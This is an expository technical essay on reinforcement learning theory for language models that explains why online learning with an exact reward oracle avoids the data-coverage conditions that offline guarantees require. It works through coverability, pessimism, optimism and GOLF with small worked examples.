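# Why online learning against an exact reward does not need a dataset that covers good policies

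## Background: policies, rewards and three kinds of coverage

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program takes an action, receives a numerical score for how good it was, and adjusts its behaviour to get high scores more often. Developers of language models use it after pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to continue text from a very large corpus. The scores may come from people who compare two answers, or from software that checks a proof or runs code against tests.

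In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns only from a fixed record of past actions and their scores. In online reinforcement learning, it chooses actions as it learns and sees how each one scores. Guarantees for offline learning require the record to contain enough of what a good decision rule would do, a condition that guarantees for online learning don't have. To compare the two, we need fairly exact definitions, because "coverage" has more than one meaning in this literature.

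### A language model as a policy

A policy is a rule that gives each situation a probability distribution over actions. A language model is a policy if we treat the prompt x as the situation and the whole response y as the action; π(y|x) is then the probability that the model answers x with y. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) uses this setup, and most of the notation below comes from it. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024), the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds one token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The two setups are equivalent for questions about how much data a learner needs, because the only randomness between tokens comes from the model's own choices.

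Each response earns a reward r\*(x,y), a number between 0 and some maximum R_max. A single score for the finished response is an outcome reward, and a score for each intermediate step is a process reward. The expected reward of a policy is its average score when prompts arrive from their usual distribution and the policy answers them:

J(π) = E[ r\*(x,y) ], with y drawn from π(·|x).

Training starts from a pre-trained base model, π_ref. The expected reward J contains no reference to that model, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that maximising J alone therefore opens the door to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities that the model had before. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away:

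J_β(π) = J(π) − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π favours responses that the base model rarely produces. The number β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty.

The best policy under the penalised objective has a closed form:

π\*_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r\*(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

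where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective. The result is J_β(π) = β·E[log Z(x)] − β·KL(π‖π\*_β). Only the last term depends on π, and it vanishes exactly when π equals π\*_β. So the optimal policy is the base model with each response reweighted by its reward. Because rewards are never negative, Z(x) is at least 1, and the optimal policy can raise the probability of a response by a factor of exp(R_max/β) at most. With R_max = 1 that cap is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01 it has more than forty digits, which is no limit in practice.

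### Where the scores come from

An offline learner receives a fixed dataset of prompts, responses and labels, and cannot get labels for other responses. Xie and colleagues describe the classical setup for language models, in which the base model writes two responses to each prompt and a person or another model marks the better one. Theorists usually assume that these labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which y is preferred to y′ with probability 1/(1 + exp(r\*(x,y′) − r\*(x,y))). The labels are noisy and give information only about reward differences. If a correct response has reward 1 and a wrong one has reward 0, the correct one is preferred about 73% of the time.

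An online learner has access to a reward oracle, which scores any response the learner submits. The learner can choose each response based on earlier scores. Foster and colleagues treat offline learning as the special case in which all the responses come from π_ref, regardless of earlier scores. They count reward queries separately from the samples that the algorithm draws from the model. The two counts can differ widely, since an algorithm may draw many responses and submit only a few for scoring.

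The choice of responses is the important part of this definition. Choosing which items in a fixed pool to label is a weaker power. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) analyses a setting where a vector of features describes each action, and shows that if the pool misses any feature direction that the optimal policy uses, no strategy for choosing which items to label can recover it.

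An exact reward is a reward oracle whose score always equals r\*(x,y). The oracle in Foster and colleagues' paper is more general, since its scores only need to average to r\*(x,y). A verifier is a program, such as a proof checker or a test suite, that accepts or rejects a response. A verifier that accepts all correct responses and no others supplies an exact reward of 1 or 0. Many verifiers make errors, and a wrong response that a verifier accepts is called a false positive.

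The two settings also favour opposite ways of handling uncertainty. Offline algorithms often use pessimism, which ranks policies by the lowest value consistent with the data, while online algorithms often use optimism, which ranks them by the highest such value. Jiang and Xie (2025) draw this contrast in their survey, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*.

### One prompt and a thousand responses

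A small example illustrates most of the argument. It has one prompt with 1,000 possible responses, exactly one of which is correct. The correct response has reward 1 and the others have reward 0. The base model gives the correct response probability 1/10,000 and divides the rest evenly among the 999 wrong ones. The learner can draw samples but is not given the probabilities, and before it has any data it assigns every response an equal chance of being correct.

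Suppose first that the learner is offline and has a log of 200 samples from the base model, each with its exact reward. The chance that all 200 miss the correct response is (1 − 1/10,000)^200, or about 98%. When that happens, the log rules out at most 200 responses. At least 800 remain, and the data doesn't distinguish between them, so no rule can pick the correct one with probability above 1 in 800, even though every reward in the log is exact. A much longer log would help, since 30,000 samples would include the correct response about 95% of the time.

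Suppose the learner can now submit responses to an exact checker. If the learner tries the 1,000 candidates in a random order, it finds the correct one after about 500 queries on average and 1,000 at most. These counts don't depend on any dataset or on the base model.

Trying candidates in order is a simple case of deliberate exploration, in which the learner chooses responses because their reward is still uncertain. Most language model training uses passive exploration, in which the algorithm samples from its current policy and has the samples scored, with no mechanism for seeking out new responses. If the learner keeps sampling from the base model until the checker accepts a response, it needs about 10,000 draws on average. Remembering which responses have failed would reduce the number of reward queries to at most 1,000, but the learner would still have to draw the 10,000 samples.

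The example makes enumeration look more practical than it is. A response of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^470 possible forms, too many for any learner to try one by one. Online learning at that scale needs some structure that lets the score of one response give information about many others.

### Data coverage, base-model coverage and coverability

All three quantities are ratios of probabilities, and in all three a small number is good news.

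**Data coverage** compares a policy with the distribution μ that produced a fixed dataset. For a comparison policy π, Jiang and Xie measure it by the largest ratio between what the policy does and what the data contain. For single responses that is

C_π = max over x and y of π(y|x)/μ(y|x).

The older name for C_π is the concentrability coefficient. It is infinite if π ever gives a response that μ never produces. A guarantee may need C_π to be small for one good comparison policy (single-policy coverage) or for every policy in the learner's class Π (all-policy coverage), which is a much stronger requirement on the dataset. In the example, the policy that always gives the correct response has C_π = 1/(1/10,000) = 10,000 when the log comes from the base model.

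Some versions of the coefficient are less strict. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) averages the ratio over the comparison policy's own responses instead of taking its maximum. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) applies an averaged coefficient to reward models, which are networks trained to predict human preferences. A reward model's error on its training data can grow by that factor once the policy moves to responses that were rare in those data. Jiang and Xie show that when rewards depend on a few features that responses share, the data need only contain the feature directions that the comparison policy uses, so the coefficient can stay finite even when the plain ratio does not. This relaxation does not help with the thousand responses, because they share no features.

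**Base-model coverage** compares the target policy with the model from which training starts. Foster and colleagues define it as

sup over x and y of π\*_β(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

They informally read the coefficient as the number of responses one must draw from the base model before a high reward turns up by chance. It never exceeds exp(R_max/β), the cap derived earlier. In the example, it depends on the strength of the penalty. At β = 1 the optimal policy barely differs from the base model. The ratio is about 2.7, and the correct response has a probability of only about 0.03%. At β = 0.1 the ratio is about 6,900, and the optimal policy gives the correct response 69% of the time. As β approaches zero, the ratio approaches 10,000. A small coefficient can therefore mean either that the base model is already good or that the penalty is too strong for the optimal policy to be much better.

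*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that limiting the KL divergence does not limit this ratio. A policy that gives the correct response with probability 1%, and otherwise behaves like the base model, can be a hundred times more likely than the base model to give that response while its divergence from the base model is only about 0.04.

When the log consists of base-model samples, data coverage and base-model coverage have the same denominator, so they are easy to confuse. They differ once the data have another source. If a teacher writes the correct response into one log entry in ten, the data-coverage coefficient falls to 10 and an offline learner will find the answer in almost any log of 200 entries, but the base model's probability of producing that answer does not change.

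**Coverability** involves neither a dataset nor a base model. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it as the best data-coverage coefficient that any single distribution could achieve for all policies in a class at once:

inf over μ, sup over π in Π, sup over x and y, of π(y|x)/μ(y|x).

No one needs to have the distribution μ that attains this minimum, or even know what it is. For the class of all policies in the example, the best μ is uniform. It gives every response probability 1/1,000, and any other choice gives at least one response a lower probability, so coverability is 1,000. A smaller class can have lower coverability. If the learner knew that the correct response was one of 20 candidates, it could restrict itself to the 20 policies that each always give one of them. Coverability would then be 20, even though the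 base model would be no more likely to produce the correct response. The 2022 paper gives a less artificial example, a video game whose screen can show an enormous number of images but whose underlying machine has few states. Coverability in that game scales with the number of machine states.

The symbol C_cov has two meanings in these papers. The 2022 paper and *Exploratory Preference Optimization* use it for coverability, and the latter uses C_conc for the worst ratio between any policy in the class and π_ref. Foster and colleagues use C_cov for base-model coverage. The argument in brackets usually shows which is meant, since coverability takes a whole class, as in C_cov(Π), and base-model coverage takes a single policy, as in C_cov(π\*_β). In the example, coverability is 1,000 and base-model coverage can be close to 10,000, so confusing them can cause a nearly tenfold error even in a toy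 problem.

Huang and colleagues quote an offline guarantee and an online guarantee that show the difference plainly. Both concern preference labels, with rewards between 0 and R, and both leave out logarithmic factors. Offline, with n labelled comparisons from a data-collecting policy π_D, the learned policy falls short of any comparison policy π in its class by at most about

e^(2R)·Cov(π|π_D)/√n,

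where Cov(π|π_D) is their averaged form of data coverage. Online, over T rounds, the average shortfall from the optimal policy is at most about

R·e^(2R)·√(Cov_∞(Π)/T),

where Cov_∞(Π) is coverability. Both guarantees assume realizability, meaning that the learner's model class contains the true reward or the optimal policy, so that assumption cannot explain the difference. The policy π_D, which governs the offline bound, is absent from the online one. The 2022 paper by Xie and colleagues describes the general pattern: offline theory has coverage conditions in the place where online theory has exploration conditions, which limit how much a learner must try before it can do well. Where, then, did the coverage condition go when the learner gained the right to choose its own responses, and how much of the old cost remains in what replaced it?

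## What offline guarantees promise and why they need covering data

An offline learner with preference labels estimates a reward from the comparisons in its log, then looks for a policy that scores well under that estimate. But a policy can score well because it favours responses on which the log has little information, where the estimate may be badly wrong. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analysed a remedy, pessimistic maximum likelihood, in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. Their guarantee for it depends on the log's coverage.

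### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

The method assumes that each prompt and response pair has a known vector of d features, φ(x,y), and that the reward is a weighted sum of those features, r\*(x,y) = θ\*·φ(x,y). In a language model, the features usually come from the network with its last layer removed, so learning the reward means learning d weights. The method also assumes that the feature vectors have length at most L, that the weight vector has length at most B, and that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.

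The learner first fits the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing the θ̂ that makes the observed labels most probable. The fit depends on y and y′ only through the difference between their feature vectors, z = φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′).

It then builds a confidence set, a region of weight vectors that contains θ\* with probability at least 1 − δ. The shape of the region depends on the matrix V, the average of zzᵀ over the n comparisons. For any direction u, the number uᵀVu measures how much the compared responses differed along u. It is zero if they never did. The set contains every θ with

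‖θ − θ̂‖_V ≤ w, where w = C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n)).

Here ‖u‖_V means √(uᵀVu), C is a numerical constant, and γ depends on the range of possible rewards. The region extends further in directions that appear less often in the logged comparisons.

Next, the learner scores each policy by the lowest expected reward that any weights in the set give it. If φ_π is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, that lowest value is

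J⁻(π) = θ̂·(φ_π − φ₀) − w·‖φ_π − φ₀‖_{V⁻¹},

the estimated value minus a penalty for uncertainty. The output is the policy π̂ with the highest J⁻.

The penalty subtracts a fixed vector φ₀ from each response's features because comparisons give information only about reward differences. Suppose a prompt has two responses, with features (1,1) and (1,0). Every comparison between them has z = (0,1) or its negative, so the log gives no information about the weight on the first feature. Without φ₀, the penalty would be infinite for both responses, even though a long log is enough to determine which is better. Subtracting φ₀ = (1,0) from both makes the penalties finite. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as φ₀.

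With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy π̂ then falls short of any comparison policy π by at most

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n)) · ‖φ_π − φ₀‖_{V⁻¹}.

The bound shrinks with n at the usual statistical rate, so four times as many comparisons of the same kind halve it. It grows with √d because more features mean more weights to estimate. The factor 1/γ grows exponentially with the reward range, because labels between very unequal responses carry little information. The better response wins 98.2% of the time when its reward is higher by 4 and 99.3% when it is higher by 5, so distinguishing the two cases takes many labels.

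The last factor measures data coverage. Suppose that φ_π − φ₀ is one unit long, that a share p of the logged comparisons differ by one unit in that direction, and that the rest do not differ in it. The norm is then 1/√p and the bound is proportional to √(d/(pn)), so only the pn relevant comparisons count. With p = 1%, a log of 100,000 comparisons gives the same bound as 1,000 relevant ones. With p = 0, the norm is infinite. The full version of the theorem keeps it finite by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to V, but this also widens the confidence set. When p = 0, the product of the set's width and the norm therefore never falls below a fixed multiple of B, however long the log.

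This norm is closely related to the ratio C_π from the previous section. If the log records rewards for single responses and each response has its own feature, the squared norm (with φ₀ = 0) for a policy that always answers y is 1/μ(y), which equals C_π. Jiang and Xie point out that when responses share features, the data need to cover only one direction, that of the comparison policy's average feature vector.

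A better algorithm could not remove the coverage factor. Zhu and colleagues show that, for some choice of features and a long enough log, every algorithm has a worst-case shortfall of at least a constant times Λ·√(d/n) over the problems in which the norm for the optimal policy is at most Λ. The pessimistic method matches this bound up to constants.

The guarantee is harder to apply in practice. If the reward model is a full neural network, the learner cannot compute the confidence set directly, and if the reward is not linear in its weights, the paper's error bound includes a term that does not shrink with more data. Zhu and colleagues suggest approximations and interpret the usual KL penalty as a rough form of pessimism, since it keeps the policy close to the model whose responses the data cover.

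### Why pessimism pays only for the comparison policy

The proof that coverage of one policy is enough takes three lines, and Jiang and Xie give it in a form that applies well beyond linear rewards. Suppose the confidence set does contain θ\*, and measure all values relative to φ₀, which cancels from any difference. Then

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π) − J⁻(π̂), because J⁻ is never above the true value;

≤ J(π) − J⁻(π), because π̂ has the highest J⁻ of all policies;

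≤ 2w·‖φ_π − φ₀‖_{V⁻¹}, because θ\* and the worst-case weights both lie within w of θ̂.

The uncertainty about π̂ has dropped out, so the bound depends only on the uncertainty about π, even if the learner has little information about many other policies. The bound also holds for every π at once, so if the log covers the optimal policy badly and a decent policy well, the learner still does about as well as the decent one.

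A greedy learner skips the penalty and picks the policy π_g with the highest estimated value Ĵ. The same kind of argument gives

J(π) − J(π_g) ≤ |J(π) − Ĵ(π)| + |Ĵ(π_g) − J(π_g)|.

The extra term is the estimation error at the policy the learner chose. The learner chose that policy because its estimated value was high, so the estimate is likely to be too high. Nobody can know in advance which policy the learner will choose, so a general guarantee has to assume that the data cover every policy in the class.

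Zhu and colleagues give a small example in which greed fails. It has one prompt and four responses, and the true weights on the two features are −1 and 0.1. (A third feature is zero for every response and does no work.)

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | n − 1 with B |
| B | (1, 0) | −1 | n − 1 with A, one with C |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | one with B |
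| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | none |

Only the single comparison of B with C gives evidence about the first feature. B is worse than C, but labels are noisy, so B wins about 27% of the time. When B wins, the fitted weight on the first feature is positive, and A or B gets the highest estimate. The greedy learner then picks one of them, whose reward is at least 1 below that of D, the best response. The proof shows that the expected shortfall is above 0.1 when n is above 500. A longer log does not help, because all the additional comparisons are between A and B.

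The pessimistic learner subtracts a large penalty from A and B because only one comparison in n measures the first feature, so pn = 1 and the penalty for that feature never shrinks. The learner's shortfall is at most a constant times log(1/δ)/√n. D does not appear in the logged data, but the data still cover it well because A and B differ in exactly the feature that D has.

The all-policy condition came first, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to work by Munos in 2007 and later authors. For text, the difference between the two conditions is enormous. Jiang and Xie consider a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to its own endpoint and each path is a policy. The largest density ratio over all policies is then at least the number of paths, whatever the dataset. Text generation has this structure, and the 100-token responses mentioned earlier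 give about 10^470 paths.

Theorists have since weakened the condition further. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies learning from preferences between whole sequences of actions, but requires the data to cover only the individual situations the optimal policy meets and the actions it takes in them. When a robot navigates a maze, many routes pass through the same room, so this condition is much weaker than covering whole routes. For a language model, it is only slightly weaker if coverage is measured as a density ratio, because the situation at the last token contains all the earlier tokens.

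A KL penalty reduces the advantage of pessimism over greedy learning. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that a learner can use its point estimates without pessimism and reach a shortfall of ε with a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε. The formula for the optimal penalised policy suggests why, since every policy of that form stays within a factor exp(R_max/β) of the base model. A log of base-model samples therefore covers all of them to that extent, including the greedy learner's choice. The result still contains a data-coverage coefficient, as does the guarantee in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026), which allows the log to come from a policy other than the base model but assumes that this policy covers the optimal one.

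### Two reward functions that fit the same log

The coverage condition remains in all these refinements because a log can lack the data needed to tell which response is better. For example, a log for one prompt might include a familiar response many times, perhaps compared with clearly worse ones, but never include a novel response. In one possible world, the familiar response has reward 1/2 and the novel response has reward 0. In another, the novel response has reward 1 and everything else is the same.

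Both worlds produce logs with the same distribution, because the rewards differ only where the log has no entries. Any algorithm, even a randomized one, must therefore give the novel response the same probability q in both worlds. Its expected shortfall is q/2 in the world where the novel response is bad and (1 − q)/2 in the world where it is good. These add up to 1/2, so at least one is 1/4 or more. Neither a longer log nor exact scores in place of noisy labels would help.

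A pessimistic learner also falls short in one of the two worlds. It picks the familiar response, which earns a reward of 1/2 in both worlds but is optimal in only one, and falls short by 1/2 in the other. This shortfall is consistent with its guarantee because the log doesn't cover the policy that answers with the novel response. A learner that minimises its worst shortfall would toss a coin between the two responses and fall short by 1/4 in either world. Jiang and Xie treat the choice between maximising the worst-case reward and minimising the worst-case regret as a matter of preference, since the two aims can lead to different policies.

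The argument works only if both reward functions are in the learner's class. In the example with four responses, they are not both in it. D is missing from the log, but if the reward is linear, the difference in reward between A and B determines how D compares with C. A response missing from the log is therefore a problem only if the learner's assumptions don't determine its reward from the logged data.

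A dataset can also cover a policy, but poorly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the example of a log from a maintenance crew that replaces a machine at nine inspections out of ten. About 86% of the log's weight falls on replacing a machine in good condition, which the target policy never does. Only 4.2% falls on replacing a worn one, the action on which data would most help evaluate the target policy. Because the log covers the target policy, estimates of the policy's value converge to the truth, but they are much noisier than the size of the log would suggest.

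*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the error of offline learning from preference data. The bound applies to any learner that receives n labelled pairs sampled from the base model and tries to recover the optimal policy under a KL penalty. In the worst case, the expected KL divergence between the optimal policy and the learned one is at least of order C/n once n exceeds roughly C·d², where C is a feature-based coverage coefficient. For smaller n, the lower bound stays at order 1/d². So to reach a small error ε, the learner needs at least on the order of C/ε comparisons.

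Kim and colleagues' construction shows how C can become large. The optimal policy spreads its probability almost evenly over d responses. The base model gives one response nearly all the probability and makes each of the others about e^R times less likely, where R measures the distance between the two policies' parameters. Most logged pairs then contain the same response twice, and comparing a response with itself gives no information. C is of order e^R, or roughly 22,000 at R = 10. This is a worst case, and they note that C can be much smaller when responses share features.

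### How well logs cover language models

Nobody can compute the coefficient exactly for a real problem, because it depends on the optimal policy, which the learner is trying to find. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists approximate checks that use a candidate policy instead. One is to train a classifier to tell the dataset's actions from the candidate's; if the classifier does no better than chance, the ratio is close to 1. Another is to compute leverage scores, which show how well the data represent each direction in feature space.

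Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, made an early attempt to judge coverage for language models. They took Google's Gemma-7B-it as the source of data for aligning the smaller Gemma-2B-it. Over 15,000 prompts, the average KL divergence between the two models was 456.4. They also cited earlier training runs by Bai and colleagues, in which the average ratio of the trained policy's probability of a response to the initial model's exceeded e^25, or about 70 billion. They concluded that the coverage coefficient "probably explodes in realistic scenarios".

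This conclusion is hard to avoid for the plain density ratio. The logarithm of the largest ratio between two policies is at least the KL divergence of the first from the second, so a divergence of 456 implies a ratio of at least about 10^198, which no dataset could be large enough to offset. But the divergence of 456 is between the two models as released, whereas the guarantee concerns the policy that Gemma-2B-it should become after alignment.

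A more serious reservation is that the theorem in the same paper does not use the density ratio. Its coefficient is a preference model's squared error on the target policy's responses divided by its squared error on the logged ones. A preference model trained on one language model's answers may still judge another's quite well, even though the two may almost never write the same answer word for word. The KL divergence does not measure how well the preference model transfers, so the size of the theorem's coefficient remains unknown even for these two models. The check also dates from 2024 and covers one pair of small models.

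Ye and colleagues' own experiments suggest that offline training can work where the density ratio would lead us to expect failure. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of preference pairs, and the trained model beat the original in 87.9% of comparisons on 3,000 held-out prompts. The preference model that had labelled the training data also judged these comparisons, which inflates the result. On AlpacaEval 2, a separate benchmark judged by a GPT-4 model, the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 4.6% to 9.4%.

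An online version, which sampled new responses from the improving model and had them labelled over three rounds, reached 17.7%. It also queried the preference model more often for each prompt, so some of the extra gain may come from having more labels. An offline learner can evidently improve on its starting point without a useful guarantee. Ye and colleagues doubted that a learner could meet the more demanding goal of finding the optimal policy from a dataset collected in advance, so they studied learners that can ask for new labels during training.

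## Why online guarantees do not mention the dataset

An online learner can use the uncertainty that an offline learner has to avoid, because it can collect new scores. In round t, it tries the policy π_t that maximizes J⁺(π), the highest expected reward that π gets under any reward function consistent with the learner's data. This strategy is called optimism, and its basic guarantee has nearly the same three-line proof as the guarantee for pessimism.

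### Optimism as the mirror image of pessimism

Suppose the confidence set contains the true reward, let π\* be the optimal policy, and let J⁻(π) be the lowest consistent value, as before. Then

J(π\*) − J(π_t) ≤ J⁺(π\*) − J(π_t), because J⁺ is never below the true value;

≤ J⁺(π_t) − J(π_t), because π_t has the highest J⁺ of all policies;

≤ J⁺(π_t) − J⁻(π_t), because J⁻ is never above the true value.

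In the pessimistic proof, the uncertainty about the learner's own choice dropped out, leaving the uncertainty about the comparison policy. Here the uncertainty about the optimal policy π\* drops out instead, so the shortfall in a round is at most the gap between the best and worst case for the policy the learner has just tried. This holds even if the learner has no data on π\*.

This would be a bad tradeoff for an offline learner, because the log often has little information about π_t. An online learner, however, gets new scores for π_t's own responses. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* explains that either the optimistic view is correct and the learner earns a high reward, or it is wrong and the learner gets data that correct it.

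In the earlier example, the familiar response has reward 1/2 and the novel one has reward 0 or 1. An optimistic learner with exact scores tries the novel response once. If the reward is 0, the learner loses 1/2 in that round and nothing afterwards, and if it is 1, the learner loses nothing. A pessimistic learner with exact scores never tries the novel response, so it loses 1/2 in every round if that response has reward 1.

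The regret is the sum of these losses over T rounds. If the learner finishes by picking one of its T policies at random, its expected shortfall is the regret divided by T. The learner therefore eventually finds a good policy if its regret grows more slowly than T, which requires the losses to shrink over time.

### How the uncertainty runs out

In this example, a learner chooses among three possible responses to one prompt, and the scores are noisy. We assume that after n tries of a response, the learner's estimate of its average score is within 1/√n of the true average. The learner always tries the response whose estimate plus 1/√n is highest. For simplicity, the table assumes that every estimate equals the true average.

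| Response | True average | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 6 tries, ±0.41 | 87 tries, ±0.11 | 978 tries, ±0.03 |
| B | 0.5 | 3 tries, ±0.58 | 11 tries, ±0.30 | 19 tries, ±0.23 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 try, ±1.00 | 2 tries, ±0.71 | 3 tries, ±0.58 |
| Regret so far | | 1.2 | 3.4 | 5.6 |

After 1,000 rounds, the learner's estimate of C is still very imprecise, but it doesn't need to be better, because even the best case for C, 0.1 + 0.58 = 0.68, is below the 0.7 that A earns. In real algorithms the margin includes a slowly growing factor, so they would occasionally try C again. The learner has in effect collected a dataset that covers the best response well and the others only enough to rule them out. With exact scores, trying each response once would be enough, and the regret would be 0.8.

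To bound the regret without knowing the true averages, we add up the margins. If the learner tries a response n times, the margins at those tries add up to about 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, which is less than 2√n. With K responses and T rounds, the total is largest when the tries are spread evenly, at about 2√(KT). The gap between best and worst case is twice the margin, so the regret is at most about 4√(KT). For the table, this bound is 219, while the actual regret is 5.6. The bound is loose because it also holds for problems where the responses are almost equally good and take much longer to tell apart.

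For text, K is too large for the bound to be useful, but it drops out of the bound if responses share features. Let V be a small multiple λ of the identity matrix plus the sum of uuᵀ over the feature vectors u tried so far. The squared uncertainty about a new vector u is then proportional to s = uᵀV⁻¹u. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard formula for updating V⁻¹ after each comparison, which implies that trying u reduces s to s/(1 + s). If s starts at 1, repeated tries reduce it to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the same pattern as in the table.

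Each try also multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + s. For vectors of length at most 1 in d dimensions, the determinant can't exceed (λ + T/d)^d, so

Σ log(1 + s_t) ≤ d·log(1 + T/(λd)).

This is called a potential argument. Each surprise uses up part of a budget that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. With d = 100, λ = 1 and a million rounds, the budget is about 921, so s can be 1 or more in at most about 1,330 of them. The calculation does not use the number of possible responses.

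Zhang and colleagues apply this measure to language models. They average a frozen model's internal activations over the tokens of a response, project the result to a fixed number of dimensions, and add a bonus for comparisons in rarely tried directions. They replace the theoretical size of the margin with an estimate from past data, so the guarantee does not apply exactly to the practical version.

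For reward functions that are not linear in known features, theorists use a more general limit on total uncertainty, the eluder dimension. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) defines the uncertainty about a response as the most that two candidate reward functions can disagree on it, relative to how much they disagreed on the responses tried so far. The eluder dimension is the largest possible sum of the squared uncertainties, each capped at 1, over T rounds. It can be very large for rich function classes.

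### GOLF and coverability

Coverability leads to another budget, which depends on how much the policies in a class overlap. Xie and colleagues proved the main result about coverability in 2022, for a learner that takes H actions in a row, such as the H tokens of a response, and sees a new state after each one.

They analysed GOLF, an algorithm that Jin and colleagues had introduced in 2021. The learner has a finite class F of candidate value functions. A value function predicts, for each state and action, the total reward from that step on if all later actions are the best ones. A correct prediction equals the immediate reward plus the expected best prediction at the next state, and the discrepancy between the two sides is the Bellman error. In each round GOLF does three things:

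1. It keeps the functions in F whose squared errors on the data so far are close to the smallest possible.
2. Among these, it picks the function that predicts the highest total reward from the starting state.
3. It follows that function's best actions for one episode of H steps and adds the results to its data.

If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the regret is at most a constant times

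H·√(C_cov·T·log(TH|F|/δ)·log T).

Leaving out the logarithms of T, H and 1/δ, the bound is H√(C_cov·T·log|F|), so reducing the shortfall to ε takes about H²·C_cov·log|F|/ε² episodes. The bound has no term that depends on a dataset. For a single choice among K responses, C_cov is at most K, which gives the same √(KT) as the margins in the table.

The theorem also assumes completeness: if any function in F is used to predict the value at the next step, the function computed from it for the current step must also be in F. This is stronger than realizability, which only requires F to contain the true value function. It is also harder to satisfy, because adding a function to F can break completeness if the function computed from it is missing. Xie and colleagues could not determine whether coverability and realizability are enough without completeness.

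Their proof starts from a second way to compute coverability. At each step, the cumulative reachability is the sum, over all states and actions, of the highest probability with which any policy in the class reaches that state and action. Its largest value over the H steps equals the coverability, C_cov. For example, if one policy gives responses 1 and 2 with probability 1/2 each, and another gives responses 1 and 3 with probability 1/2 each, the highest probability for each of the three responses is 1/2, so coverability is 1.5. It would be 2 if the policies had no responses in common and 1 if they were identical.

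To see why the two quantities are equal, let μ\* be the distribution proportional to the highest probabilities. The largest ratio of any policy's probability to μ\* is the sum of those highest probabilities. No other distribution can make the largest ratio smaller, because its probabilities must also add up to 1.

The proof then splits the life of each state–action pair into two phases.

**The burn-in phase** for a pair lasts until its probabilities under the policies tried so far sum to at least C_cov times its probability under μ\*. During this phase, the chosen value function may be badly wrong about the pair. No single policy reaches the pair with a probability above that threshold, so the sum is at most twice the threshold when the phase ends. Since μ\* sums to 1, these limits add up to 2C_cov over all pairs. Burn-in therefore adds at most 2C_cov to the regret for each of the H steps,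 no matter how many rounds follow. Some pairs never leave this phase, but the learner reaches them so rarely that they add little regret.

In the stable phase, the learner has enough data on the pair for its past errors to be informative. The squared errors of the function that GOLF picks, added up over the past policies, are at most about log|F|, because GOLF has discarded the functions that fit worse. How much larger the error can be under the new policy depends on the ratio between the new policy's probability of reaching the pair and the sum of the earlier policies' probabilities. For a pair that every policy reaches equally often, the ratios are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to about log T. Over all pairs, cumulative reachability limits the total to about C_cov·log T. The squared errors add up to at most about T·log|F| over all rounds. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bound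 for one step is the square root of the product of these two totals.

An offline learner would need samples from a distribution like μ\*, but GOLF never computes or searches for μ\*, which appears only in the proof. GOLF's use of squared errors matters because positive and negative errors can cancel in an average. Xie and colleagues construct a problem with d irrelevant background states in which coverability stays constant and GOLF's regret grows only with √(log d). OLIVE, an earlier algorithm that uses average errors, needs a number of episodes proportional to d.

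### Why covering the best policy is not enough

Offline, the data only need to cover one good policy. The equivalent condition online, that some distribution covers the best policy well, can't distinguish easy problems from hard ones because every problem meets it. The best policy produces such a distribution itself. The ratio of that distribution to itself is 1 everywhere, so the coefficient takes its lowest possible value in every problem. Xie and colleagues conclude that a useful condition for online learning has to require more uniform coverage across policies.

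In the problem with 1,000 responses, a log from the best policy would contain the correct response in every entry, so an offline learner could find it in the first one. An online learner has no such log, and the fact that one could exist doesn't reduce the roughly 500 queries it needs on average. Single-policy coverage helps an offline learner because it has samples from the covering distribution, which show it where to look.

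All-policy coverage, by contrast, does restrict the problem just by existing. If one distribution covers every policy in the class with a ratio of 20, the policies must overlap enough that their cumulative reachability is at most 20. A learner that keeps trying new policies therefore soon runs out of unvisited places.

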